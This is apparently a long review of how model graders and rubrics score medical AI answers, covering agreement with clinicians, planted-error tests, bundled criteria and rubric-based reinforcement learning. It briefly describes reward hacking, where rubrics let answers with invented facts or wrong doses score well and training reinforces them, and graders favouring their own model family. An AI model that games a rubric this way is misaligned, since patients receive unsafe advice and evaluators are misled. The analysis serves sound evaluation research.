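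But the kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too generous, and Grok was slightly stricter. Whether the graders were lenient therefore depends partly on which clinician is used as the standard.

### Pooling several graders

Researchers often combine several graders into a jury so that their mistakes might cancel out, but a jury can't correct mistakes that all its members share, such as missing demographic bias or accepting answers that aren't cautious enough. In Rwanda, juries brought ratings only slightly closer to the clinicians', though they reduced the drop in Kinyarwanda. In the study of missing information, adding graders didn't make the marks more valid.

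A jury of AI models can do worse than its best member. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and frontier models compared the same pairs of AI answers to real questions from clinicians. They mostly agreed on the best system, but not on the order of the rest. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. For the jury it was −0.067, presumably because weaker graders outweighed the better ones.

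*SycoEval-EM* shows how a majority vote can discard a correct minority view. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled seven conversations (7.4%) as "avoidance", a rate within the range of the two physicians. The other two graders never used that label, so the majority vote reduced it to zero. Treating disagreement between graders as a warning may be more useful than averaging it away. If split votes had been referred, a clinician would have reviewed those seven conversations.

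### Questions with a definite answer

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) shows how well graders can do when they have a right answer to compare with. The study used 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five models answered each question. Ten physicians, who could see the flashcard's answer, divided up the 19,000 answers and marked them correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge.

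Pairs of physicians agreed with an average kappa of 0.612. Physicians reached a kappa of 0.709 with the consensus of their colleagues, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine model graders, reached 0.694. These two scores are close enough that the model could plausibly replace one physician in grading this kind of question.

The same physicians agreed little on how difficult the questions were. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.208, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Written guidelines covered correctness, but the physicians rated difficulty by impression. So experts can also disagree with each other when they rely only on personal judgment.

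Physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, but the model graders almost never abstained. Seven of the nine abstained on at most 0.51% of the answers (about 97 of 19,000), and two of the strongest gave a definite verdict on every answer. Because the graders so rarely mark an answer as uncertain, it is difficult to have them grade the easy answers and leave the rest to physicians.

Four of the five models that both wrote and marked answers gave their own answers higher marks than graders from other model families did. Five of six comparisons between models of the same family also pointed towards favouritism. Some of this may be leniency towards all answers, as it was in the comparison by Flathers and colleagues.

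Grading takes some subjective judgment even when the only question is whether a diagnosis is right. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a model grader and a physician agreed on 96.5% of 200 diagnoses. The disagreements were mostly about precision, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" is close enough to "pneumonia". In an emergency department, that might be close enough, because a provisional diagnosis is often sufficient to start treatment and admit the patient.

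### What a correlation can hide

The best-known evidence for letting models grade a wide range of clinical tasks comes from MedHELM, Stanford's medical benchmark, which uses a jury of models. The jury's scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* points out that hospitals may consult rankings based on such scores when they choose a model.

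It would be easy to conclude that the jury judges as well as a clinician does. But 0.43 is low, and a grader can beat it while missing much of what clinicians agree on. To see this, treat the ICC as an ordinary correlation, and suppose that each clinician's rating combines a view that all clinicians share with something personal. If two clinicians correlate at 0.43, the shared view accounts for 43% of the variance in their ratings. A grader that captured the shared view perfectly would then correlate with a single clinician at

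√0.43 = 0.66

The jury reached 0.47, so its correlation with the clinicians' shared view is 0.47 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.72. Squaring that gives 0.51, so the jury captured only about half of the variation in what clinicians agree on. If the 0.47 compares the jury with the average of several clinicians, the jury captured even less, because an average contains less personal noise.

A high correlation between total scores can also hide complete failure on one criterion. Suppose a grader matches the clinicians' marks on ten of eleven criteria but gives every answer full marks on the eleventh, demographic bias. If the clinicians' marks on the criteria vary equally and independently, the grader's total scores will still correlate with theirs at √(10/11), or about 0.95.

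The evidence for model graders is stronger for clinical summaries. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that the best grader in a study by Croxford and colleagues had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators, and that replacing a human with it didn't significantly change the reliability of the ratings. A summary is easier to grade than advice to a patient because the grader can compare it with the record. Physicians in the study had also broken quality down into nine written items beforehand.

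*LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, an article on HealthManagement.org, reports that reasoning models were closest to clinicians on qualities that depend on synthesis and structured judgement. This suggests that graders don't fail on every criterion that calls for judgement. But Li and colleagues describe a study in which graders were poor at assessing coherence, redundancy and invented facts in summaries, and sometimes matched experts' judgements less closely than an automatic measure of text similarity did.

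### Whether better wording would help

Some judgements that look like taste follow rules that nobody had written down. *Artificial Authority* describes a team that used GPT-4o to mark medical answers on six qualities, each from 0 to 3. With the same model throughout, the average error fell from 1.20 points with the original prompt to 0.94 with expert-marked examples and 0.62 with detailed scoring guidelines. Part of the gain may not carry over to new answers, because the team kept refining the prompt on the same 94 sets of questions and answers.

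Bokov and colleagues tested wording separately for each criterion. Six physicians rated AI-written second opinions on difficult published cases, again from 0 to 3. A program then generated 25 variations of the grader's instructions for each criterion and kept the one with the lowest error on 80 training cases. The table shows the average error on other cases:

| Criterion | Starting instructions | Best instructions found |
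|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Management of the patient | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Use of the patient's data | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Prioritising problems | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Rewording the criteria helped most with factual grounding, where the grader can check claims against the case. It also helped with management, which involves a lot of clinical judgement, so the benefit wasn't limited to checking facts. It didn't help with coherence of reasoning or the final conclusion, and the results for safety got slightly worse. The criterion for the conclusion covers clarity, agreement with the known diagnosis, evidence and uncertainty together, so splitting it up might have helped more than rewording it.

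These differences are small. Every figure is a whole multiple of 1/18 or 1/27, which suggests that each is based on only six to nine physician ratings, marked three times. The gains on factual grounding and management are large enough to take seriously, but the slight losses on safety and prioritising could easily be chance.

Agreement among clinicians helps show whether rewording a criterion is worth the effort. The two physicians in *SycoEval-EM* had a kappa of 0.895 with each other on appropriate refusals. They evidently share a standard, so someone could try to write it down, or train a grader on their marks as PrecepTron's developers did. The two independent clinicians had a kappa of 0.47 on appropriate uncertainty, so no wording would let a grader match both of them until they agreed on a standard.

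For now, models can check answers against criteria that name a particular fact, action or behaviour. Clinicians still have to decide which omissions matter for a given patient, whether a treatment or a degree of caution is appropriate, and whether the advice suits the people who will receive it. They can do much of this in advance by writing specific criteria, such as requiring a warning about weights falling on the abdomen. Telling the grader to look harder for missing safety advice does not replace such criteria. When DeLucia and colleagues tried it, the graders still did barely better than guessing on MedExpert.

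Disagreements about empathy are harder to settle this way. In the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, a grader agreed with experts on 89% of factual checks of hospital narratives, but agreement was only 73% on mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective. It's also less clear that clinicians, rather than lay users like those OpenAI consulted for MentalHealthBench, should set the standard. More precise wording could even make grading worse, because a reply that opens with "I'm sorry you're going through this" meets a criterion about acknowledging distress whether or not it comforts the user.

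## Errors that the criteria miss

Even a perfect grader would give points to the "I'm sorry" reply that offers no comfort, because the fault is in the criterion. If no criterion covers the dose, the grader would also give an answer that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose the same score as the correct answer. Meta-evaluations can't reveal these faults because the grader and the physicians use the same criteria.

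Two papers from September 2026 tested the rubrics themselves. *When Rubrics Fail*, by a University of Oxford team, planted medical mistakes in answers and checked whether the scores fell. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) split criteria that contained several requirements and had the same answers graded again.

### Planting one mistake in an answer

The Oxford team had OpenAI's o3 answer 500 questions from HealthBench, all 525 from HealthBench Professional and 585 English-language cases from LiveMedBench. Two other models then read each answer and decided which of 13 types of error it could contain. For example, an answer that mentions no drugs can't contain a dosage error. The team kept a type of error for an answer only if both models thought it was possible.

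Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then inserted the error into the answer without changing anything else. It didn't see the rubric, so it couldn't target or avoid particular criteria. A program checked that each edit was small. For example, a dosage error could remove at most six tokens and add at most six. Another model checked that the intended error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read naturally. If an edit failed, Gemini tried once more, and the team discarded the edit if it failed again.

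This produced 1,921 pairs of answers for HealthBench, 1,723 for HealthBench Professional and 2,700 for LiveMedBench. A model grader scored the two answers in each pair separately, using the benchmark's own rubric. The answers differ only in the planted error, so the altered answer should score lower if the rubric detects the error.

Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) judged whether the errors could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. Two of them read each of 117 HealthBench pairs, with the changed words highlighted. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they said the change could have such an effect. In one pair, the altered answer suggested aspirin for a child's ear infection. Both reviewers objected, and one explained that aspirin can give children Reye's syndrome, which is dangerous.

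The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most of their disagreements concerned invented evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and unnecessary urgency. On the other nine types of error, they agreed 84% of the time. In one disagreement, the altered answer cited an invented study for a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought the invented study wouldn't change the patient's treatment, but a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to have the operation.

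### How often the score fell

In most pairs, the planted error made no difference to the score:

| Benchmark | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The score therefore failed to fall in about 69% of pairs on HealthBench, 84% on LiveMedBench and 93% on HealthBench Professional.

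The last column works like the AUC in the completeness study by DeLucia and colleagues, but compares each original answer only with its own altered version:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the score fell + ½ × share in which it was unchanged

For HealthBench this gives 0.311 + 0.577 ÷ 2, or about 0.60. A rubric would get 0.5 if it never registered an error, or if it was right and wrong equally often. HealthBench Professional's 0.516 comes almost entirely from ties.

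Random variation in the grader probably explains many of the cases in which adding an error raised the score. When GPT-4.1 marked all the HealthBench pairs again on another day, 13.1% of them changed category. If random variation raises and lowers scores equally often, about 11 of the 31 percentage points in the first column are also due to chance, and the rubrics detected only about 20% of the errors. Some of the rises may be genuine, because an answer that needlessly sends a patient to hospital could meet a criterion about seeking urgent care.

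The overall figure also depends on the mix of errors. Invented evidence accounted for 23% of the HealthBench pairs, and the reviewers were evenly split on whether it mattered. But excluding all four disputed error types makes little difference, as the score fell in about 34% of the remaining pairs, compared with 30% of all pairs when each pair counts equally.

### Which errors the rubrics registered

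The next table breaks down the HealthBench results by type of error. The second column shows how often reviewers said the error could change the patient's care, based on 18 reviews per type. The last column shows how often the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the content that changed, according to a majority vote of three models. The table leaves out failure to ask for missing information, because only six pairs had this error.

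| Planted error | Could change care | Score fell | No specific criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 72.8% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 56.7% | 47% |
| Too much urgency | 72% | 46.6% | 47% |
| Omitted step or warning | 94% | 33.6% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 20.3% | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 72% |
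| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19.0% | 80% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 17.8% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 88% |

The results are most worrying for errors in doses and thresholds, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. Reviewers said every such error they saw could change the patient's care, but these errors lowered the score less than a fifth of the time.

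A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can easily foresee an answer that plays down the pain, so she includes a criterion about calling an ambulance. But she can't foresee every number an answer might get wrong, especially if the answer mentions drugs she hadn't thought of. The other benchmarks show a similar pattern. On LiveMedBench, the score fell most often for wrong treatments (38.0%) and too little urgency (35.9%), but for only 8.9% of wrong doses.

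Most HealthBench criteria also describe something the answer should include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes 76.1% of them this way and 22.5% as describing something the answer should leave out. If a model adds a false claim to a good answer, all the required content is still there, so the score falls only if a criterion rules out that claim. Otherwise, training a model on the score would not discourage it from making the claim.

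HealthBench's general criteria barely distinguished original answers from altered ones, with a paired AUROC of 0.541 for single verdicts. One of these criteria is against factual errors and could in theory catch errors that the other criteria miss, but the grader has to find them using its own medical knowledge.

Even when a specific criterion concerned the changed content, the paired AUROC was only 0.609, meaning the verdict favoured the original answer just 22 percentage points more often than the altered one. One reason is that the models counted a criterion as relevant to a dosage error if it mentioned the drug, so an answer with a dangerous dose of paracetamol still meets the criterion "recommends paracetamol". The original answer may also have already failed the criterion, so the error could not lower its score on that criterion. The Oxford team concludes that a criterion has to specify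 the exact fact that the error changes.

HealthBench Professional's very short rubrics probably explain many of its ties, but adding criteria doesn't by itself solve the problem. Within HealthBench, longer rubrics produced fewer ties but didn't separate the answers better overall. When the two scores differed, the original answer scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and 68% with the longest. Many of the extra criteria were unrelated to the error, so they mostly added random variation to the scores.

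### Better graders and better answers

To test how much the results depended on the grader, the Oxford team had three models grade 2,039 HealthBench pairs. This time, DeepSeek-V3.2 had inserted the errors.

| Grader | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 |

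Gemini did best, but it still did not lower the score in 60% of pairs. GLM lowered the score slightly more often but also raised it twice as often as Gemini, so much of its apparent sensitivity was probably noise.

A knowledgeable grader can partly make up for a vague rubric. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the rubrics were close to chance on unsupported extra diagnoses (0.512), but with Gemini they reached 0.780. All three graders were between 0.537 and 0.549 on wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, where knowing the correct value doesn't help if no criterion covers it.

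The graders also agreed with each other much more on specific criteria than on general ones. GPT-4.1 and Gemini gave the same verdict on 87.6% of the specific criteria (kappa 0.752) and 70.7% of the general ones (kappa 0.310). OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians only on general criteria, so its comparison may understate how consistently models can mark the rest of the benchmark, although models can still agree on a wrong verdict.

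The team also varied the model that wrote the answers. The score fell for 46.7% of the errors planted in answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, which does badly on HealthBench, compared with 38.8% for Kimi K3 and 30.8% for o3, the best of the three. The criteria therefore seem to miss more errors in answers from better models, which people have most reason to trust. Answer length explains about two-fifths of the difference. A long answer may meet a criterion in two places, so an error in one of them doesn't lower the score. The rest is unexplained.

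### Reversed sentences and irrelevant additions

A planted error changes very little of an answer. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026), in *RubricRobustness*, did progressively more damage to answers from HealthBench and the general benchmark WildBench by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random or adding irrelevant ones.

Reversed sentences lowered scores sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions lowered them much less. Often more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before the score dropped by 25%.

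The strong effect of reversing sentences can be consistent with the Oxford results. If the slope is the change in score as the share of reversed sentences goes from 0 to 1, reversing one sentence out of 30 would lower an average HealthBench score by only about 0.013. That average could easily combine one answer that loses several points with many that lose none. Scores can therefore fall sharply when most of an answer is wrong but change little or not at all when it is wrong in a single place, which is a more realistic mistake for a current model.

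Irrelevant text has little effect on the score because, under the scoring formula, extra text loses points only if the rubric has a penalty for it or the benchmark adjusts for length. This is less serious than a missed overdose. A paragraph about the history of insulin doesn't harm the woman who is afraid of needles, though it might stop her from reading as far as the safety advice.

### Criteria that state a fact

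Before planting its own errors, the Oxford team ran a controlled study on MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each have a correct answer and a false one. The study used 490 pairs of answers and three kinds of rubric. The first was a fixed list of 12 general criteria, such as "medically accurate". For the second, a model called OpenRubrics wrote about eight broad criteria for each question. For the third, a method called RubricHub produced about 29 specific ones.

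On the hard pairs, where other models had trouble spotting the false answer, the general list's performance depended on the grader's own knowledge. Its paired AUROC was 0.641 with GPT-4.1 and 0.397 with Qwen3-14B, a small model that tended to prefer the false answers. With RubricHub's criteria, which include the facts, the same graders reached 0.792 and 0.736, a much larger gain for the weaker one. This fits the idea that precise criteria shift the need for expertise from grading the answers to writing the criteria.

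The team then removed the 79% of RubricHub criteria that someone could check by looking up a fact. The remaining criteria concerned matters such as tone, structure and coverage. With only these criteria, GPT-4.1's paired AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Cutting any list by four-fifths would probably produce more ties, so this comparison overstates the importance of facts. Removing the same number of criteria at random would show by how much. The team found better evidence by looking only at criteria that at least one of the two answers met. Of these, the ones that checked a fact were about twice as likely to separate the correct answer from the false one.

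These conditions were unusually favourable for the rubrics. RubricHub had most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from, so it could predict fairly well which facts would matter. A simple program that checked whether each answer followed from the abstract did almost as well. A physician who writes a rubric before seeing any answers has no such abstract to work from.

### Two remedies and their false alarms

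Using retrieved documents to generate rubrics helps somewhat. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) compared reference answers with nearly identical altered versions. A grader using its rubrics separated the two better than a grader without a rubric, but still scored the reference answer higher in fewer than 40% of pairs.

On part of HealthBench, the Oxford team added a criterion for each type of error in its list. This worked well for some types of error. With the new criteria, the grader detected 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the unnecessary urgency and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. However, the criteria specified exactly which kinds of error to look for, and real answers can contain others. The grader also often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. A benchmark that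 used this criterion would lower a model's score for citing recent evidence.

The other remedy was to check facts without a rubric. A program broke each answer into separate claims, searched the web for each one and had a model decide whether the results supported it. The team tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the original and altered answers had received the same rubric score. The program picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it found about 78% of the errors overall.

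But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. If 10 out of 100 answers contained a planted error, the program would flag about 9 of them, some for the wrong reason, along with about 50 of the other 90. Only about one flagged answer in seven would contain a planted error, so a clinician checking them would spend most of her time on answers without one. The check may be better than this suggests, because nobody verified the original answers and some of the flags could have caught real mistakes by o3.

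A claim checker also can't find something an answer leaves out. The test excluded omissions for that reason, although reviewers rated them among the most serious errors. Specific criteria such as "says when to go to hospital" are well suited to finding omissions, so a rubric could check for the essential content and a claim checker could examine everything else, with a clinician reviewing anything flagged.

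Benchmark developers could at least measure these gaps before publishing. The three-benchmark experiment cost the Oxford team $1,136 in fees for using the models.

### Criteria that bundle several requirements

A rubric can also distort scores when it includes all the right content. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, developed a list of eight rubric failures by having experts criticise 85 rubrics for tasks such as coding, creative writing and research. They also measured how well people agreed on whether a rubric had each failure:

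| Failure | What is wrong | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses a term such as "appropriate" without defining it | 0.59 |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one criterion | 0.54 |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a fact check without supplying the fact or a source | 0.73 |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing, or is needlessly strict | 0.57 |
| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the question calls for | 0.69 |
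| Hackable | Lets an answer score highly without being good | 0.74 |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad answers similar scores | 0.86 |
| Redundant | Counts the same thing more than once | 0.70 |

The haemophilia rubric is an example of redundancy because it penalised the same missing advice twice. Human-written rubrics in the study were more often misaligned or rigid than model-written ones (63.2% against 20.0%), but less often bundled (26.3% against 60.0%). These percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, none of them medical, so they are a rough guide at best.

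Dixit and Hosseini applied the list to medical benchmarks and then tested whether bundling changes scores. This was easy to test on HealthBench Professional because its bundled criteria use the phrases "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". The researchers split each bundled criterion into separate ones, divided its points equally among them, and had the same grader mark the same answers again.

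Suppose that a criterion has three parts and is worth 6 points. After splitting, each part is worth 2:

| Parts met | "At least one of" before | "At least one of" after | "All of" before | "All of" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An answer that meets one part of the "at least one of" version earns 6 points before splitting and 2 after. An answer that meets two parts of the "all of" version earns 0 before and 4 after. If the grader marks consistently, splitting can therefore only lower scores for "at least one of" bundles and only raise them for "all of" bundles. This difference serves as a control, because both kinds of score would have fallen if the grader had just become stricter between the two rounds.

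The scores changed as predicted. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote and graded the answers, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.4 points out of 100 in the affected conversations. When GPT-5.4 graded the same answers, scores fell by 15.9 points. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them.

Most conversations have no such criteria, so the effect on the whole benchmark was smaller. Scores fell by 3.1 to 6.0 points in the first case and rose by 2.7 in the second.

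### The reversal on MentalHealthBench

Splitting a criterion has the opposite effect when its points are negative. Suppose a criterion deducts 6 points if an answer has at least one of three faults. An answer with one fault loses 6 points, but if the criterion is split into three that deduct 2 points each, the same answer loses only 2 and its score goes up.

Penalties make up 11% of the "at least one of" criteria on HealthBench Professional but 53% on MentalHealthBench. When Dixit and Hosseini split every bundled criterion on MentalHealthBench, the scores of all four models they tested rose by 0.45 to 1.42 points under one grader. Under another grader, three scores rose by 0.24 to 1.75 points and the fourth barely changed. On LiveMedBench, splitting changed scores by less than a point. This is weaker evidence because LiveMedBench doesn't mark its bundled criteria with fixed phrases, and of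 the two models that checked a sample of the automatic splits, one approved only 27% and the other 73%.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing bundled requirements as separate criteria. This would often help, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't show that the split scores are better. Suppose a criterion asks for at least one of three blood tests, any of which could confirm a diagnosis. A doctor needs to order only one, but splitting the criterion would reward ordering all three. When a criterion requires every item, splitting it could give dangerous partial credit. For example, an answer about a severe allergic reaction that says to call an ambulance and lie the patient flat, but leaves out adrenaline, would earn 4 of 6 points.

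How to score a criterion with several parts depends on whether the parts are alternatives, separate pieces of useful advice, or steps that work only together. A physician has to decide this for each criterion. If she splits the list, she could give adrenaline more points than the other items.

### Models that look for flawed criteria

Having a model find bad criteria before anyone uses them would be convenient. Using the list by Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 classed 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria as bundled and 65.4% as misaligned or rigid. It also found that the rubrics for 97.7% of the conversations were missing something.

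But Dixit and Hosseini compared five such detection judges and found large differences. The judges classed 11.4% to 29.6% of criteria as bundled, 1.6% to 41.9% of rubrics as exploitable by an answer, and 12.4% to 89.7% of rubrics as low in signal. They also disagreed about which items were flawed, with average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the type of flaw. When the same models graded answers, their kappas were 0.74 to 0.88.

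Models are therefore much more consistent at applying a criterion than at deciding whether it's a good one. A detection judge that finds something missing from nearly every rubric may be flagging unimportant gaps, as graders did in the completeness study. A planted error is better evidence of a gap, because clinicians can judge how much that particular mistake matters.

The judges had trouble detecting even bundling, which is often visible in the wording. On MentalHealthBench, two judges flagged only about 6% of the criteria that contain "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". A text search would have found all of these criteria. Someone would still have to read the results, but that is much less work than reviewing 5,262 criteria.

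### What a stable ranking leaves open

Dixit and Hosseini had two common graders score six models on 512 HealthBench Professional conversations. Splitting all the bundled criteria lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and 0.6 to 2.2 under the other, but didn't change the ranking under either. The four models on MentalHealthBench also kept their order. Switching graders did swap two models on HealthBench Professional, so the choice of grader affected the ranking more than bundling did.

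This is reassuring for someone who only wants to choose the best of these models, but less so when two models are very close. After the researchers added a seventh model, which had answered only some of the conversations, two models 0.3 points apart changed places in one grader's ranking.

Stable rankings also don't help when the score itself matters. If a hospital required at least 45 points, Qwen3.8 27B would pass with 45.6 under the original rubric and fail with 43.2 after splitting. Splitting could also change comparisons with physicians. A physician who writes briefly may name one warning sign where a chatbot lists five, so splitting "at least one of" criteria could lower the physician's score more than the chatbot's. Nobody has regraded the physicians' answers with the split criteria.

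A ranking that stays the same after splitting criteria or regrading answers is hardly evidence that the grading catches planted errors. Splitting a criterion redistributes its points without adding a new check, so if neither version mentions a dose, both will miss the same overdose. On HealthBench Professional, a wrong dose lowered the score in 3.6% of pairs and raised it in 3.6%. If two models wrote equally complete answers but one got the dose wrong in every tenth answer, they would therefore get about the same score, and splitting or regrading would not reveal which one was dangerous.

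The rankings could still be roughly right, because a model that knows enough medicine to meet most criteria probably also makes fewer of the errors they miss, such as wrong dosages. The Oxford study can't test this because it used planted errors, not ones that models made on their own. Clinicians could test it by counting dangerous errors in a random sample of answers from several models and comparing the counts with the models' rubric scores.

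## Physician-written criteria as a training reward

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model answers a medical question several times, a grader marks the answers against a rubric, and the developers adjust the model to write more answers like the ones that scored well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and doesn't need an example to copy.

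Training a model to copy good answers is simpler, but it worked badly when Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it in *ClinAlign*. They showed GPT-5.1 the physicians' criteria for 3,000 HealthBench questions, had it write answers, and trained a small model to imitate them. The small model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 questions it hadn't trained on fluctuated without lasting improvement.

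### One training step with four answers

The usual procedure is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It repeats five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used 16 answers, while Lyu and colleagues used eight.
2. A grader marks each answer against the rubric for that question.
3. The training software turns the marks into one number per answer, the reward.
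4. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
5. It makes the words of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose the question comes from the woman who is afraid of insulin needles. Under the six criteria for her question, which offer 22 points, four answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Points | Reward | Difference from average |
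|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every positive criterion | 22 | 1.00 | +0.27 |
| Too technical, and no referral about the dose | 16 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Meets every positive criterion but invents a fact | 14 | 0.64 | −0.09 |
| Leaves out the needles and the dosing advice | 12 | 0.55 | −0.18 |

The average reward is 0.73. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and has no direct effect on the second. If all four had received the same reward, every difference from the average would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question.

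However, an answer only has to score above its group's average for training to make it more likely. Suppose the first answer had met just one criterion, on why she needs insulin, for a reward of 0.23. The average would fall to 0.53, and the answer with the invented fact would be above it. Because the reward is a single number for the whole text, training would reinforce all of that answer, including the invented sentence.

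Projects calculate the reward in different ways. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, gives a formula that still separates bad answers from worse ones:

reward = (points scored + size of all possible penalties) ÷ (positive points available + size of all possible penalties)

The haemophilia answer that scored −3 out of 25, with a possible penalty of 10, would get 7/35, or 0.20. An answer that earned no points and received the full penalty would get 0. Clipping negative scores to zero, as *CLR-voyance* does, would give both answers 0.

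### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built RaR-Medicine, a training set of 20,166 medical questions, about half of which concern diagnosis. GPT-4o read a reference answer to each question and then wrote the criteria, an average of 7.5 per question. The reference answers were used in place of medical expertise, and no physician wrote or corrected the criteria.

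One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrection, and one criterion requires the lower dose. Even a weak grader can check such a criterion. But if a reference answer is wrong, the criterion will train the model to recommend the wrong dose.

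GPT-4o also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria into a reward:

- *Separate verdicts*: the grader decides on each criterion, and the software computes a weighted sum. An essential criterion counts 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. The researchers phrased pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so avoiding one earns points.
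- *One overall mark*: the grader reads the answer together with all the criteria and their labels, then gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

Training on the overall mark produced the better model. That's a little surprising, since yes-or-no criteria had done better than rating scales in Google's experiments, but here the grader was given the criteria when it chose a number. Fixed weights can also give too much credit. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the essential one still gets 1.9 out of 2.9, or 66% of the reward. A grader that gives an overall mark can give that answer a very low score.

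For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, without criteria written for each question. In one version, the grader saw only the question and answer and gave a mark from 1 to 10. In another, the grader compared the answer with the reference answer. In a third, the grader used the same four general criteria for every question, such as being concise and free of errors.

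On HealthBench, training with the overall mark and the rubric beat the first version by up to 31% in relative terms, like a rise from 20 points to 26. It also had a small but consistent advantage over training that compared answers with a reference answer. The four general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the general criteria missing what a particular question requires.

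They also repeated the training with graders of different sizes. The table gives the scores of the resulting models:

| Grader during training | Overall mark with rubric | Overall mark without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric helped the smallest grader most, by 4.7 points, and made almost no difference with the 14-billion-parameter grader. This fits the idea that written criteria replace some of the grader's own expertise. The smallest grader also produced a better model than the two larger Qwen graders did, so differences of a point or so may be chance. The result still matters because every training step needs many verdicts, and a small grader is much cheaper to run.

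### ClinAlign's corrected drafts and 119 principles

Lyu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, had physicians correct criteria that a model had drafted. They started with 103,575 questions that people had asked chatbots, each paired with two competing answers, and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones.

Three physicians each chose the better of two answers to each question. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, while 25% would be expected by chance. Individual physicians agreed with the original users' choices on only 60% to 64% of the pairs, so a reward based on users' choices would have taught the model different preferences from the physicians'.

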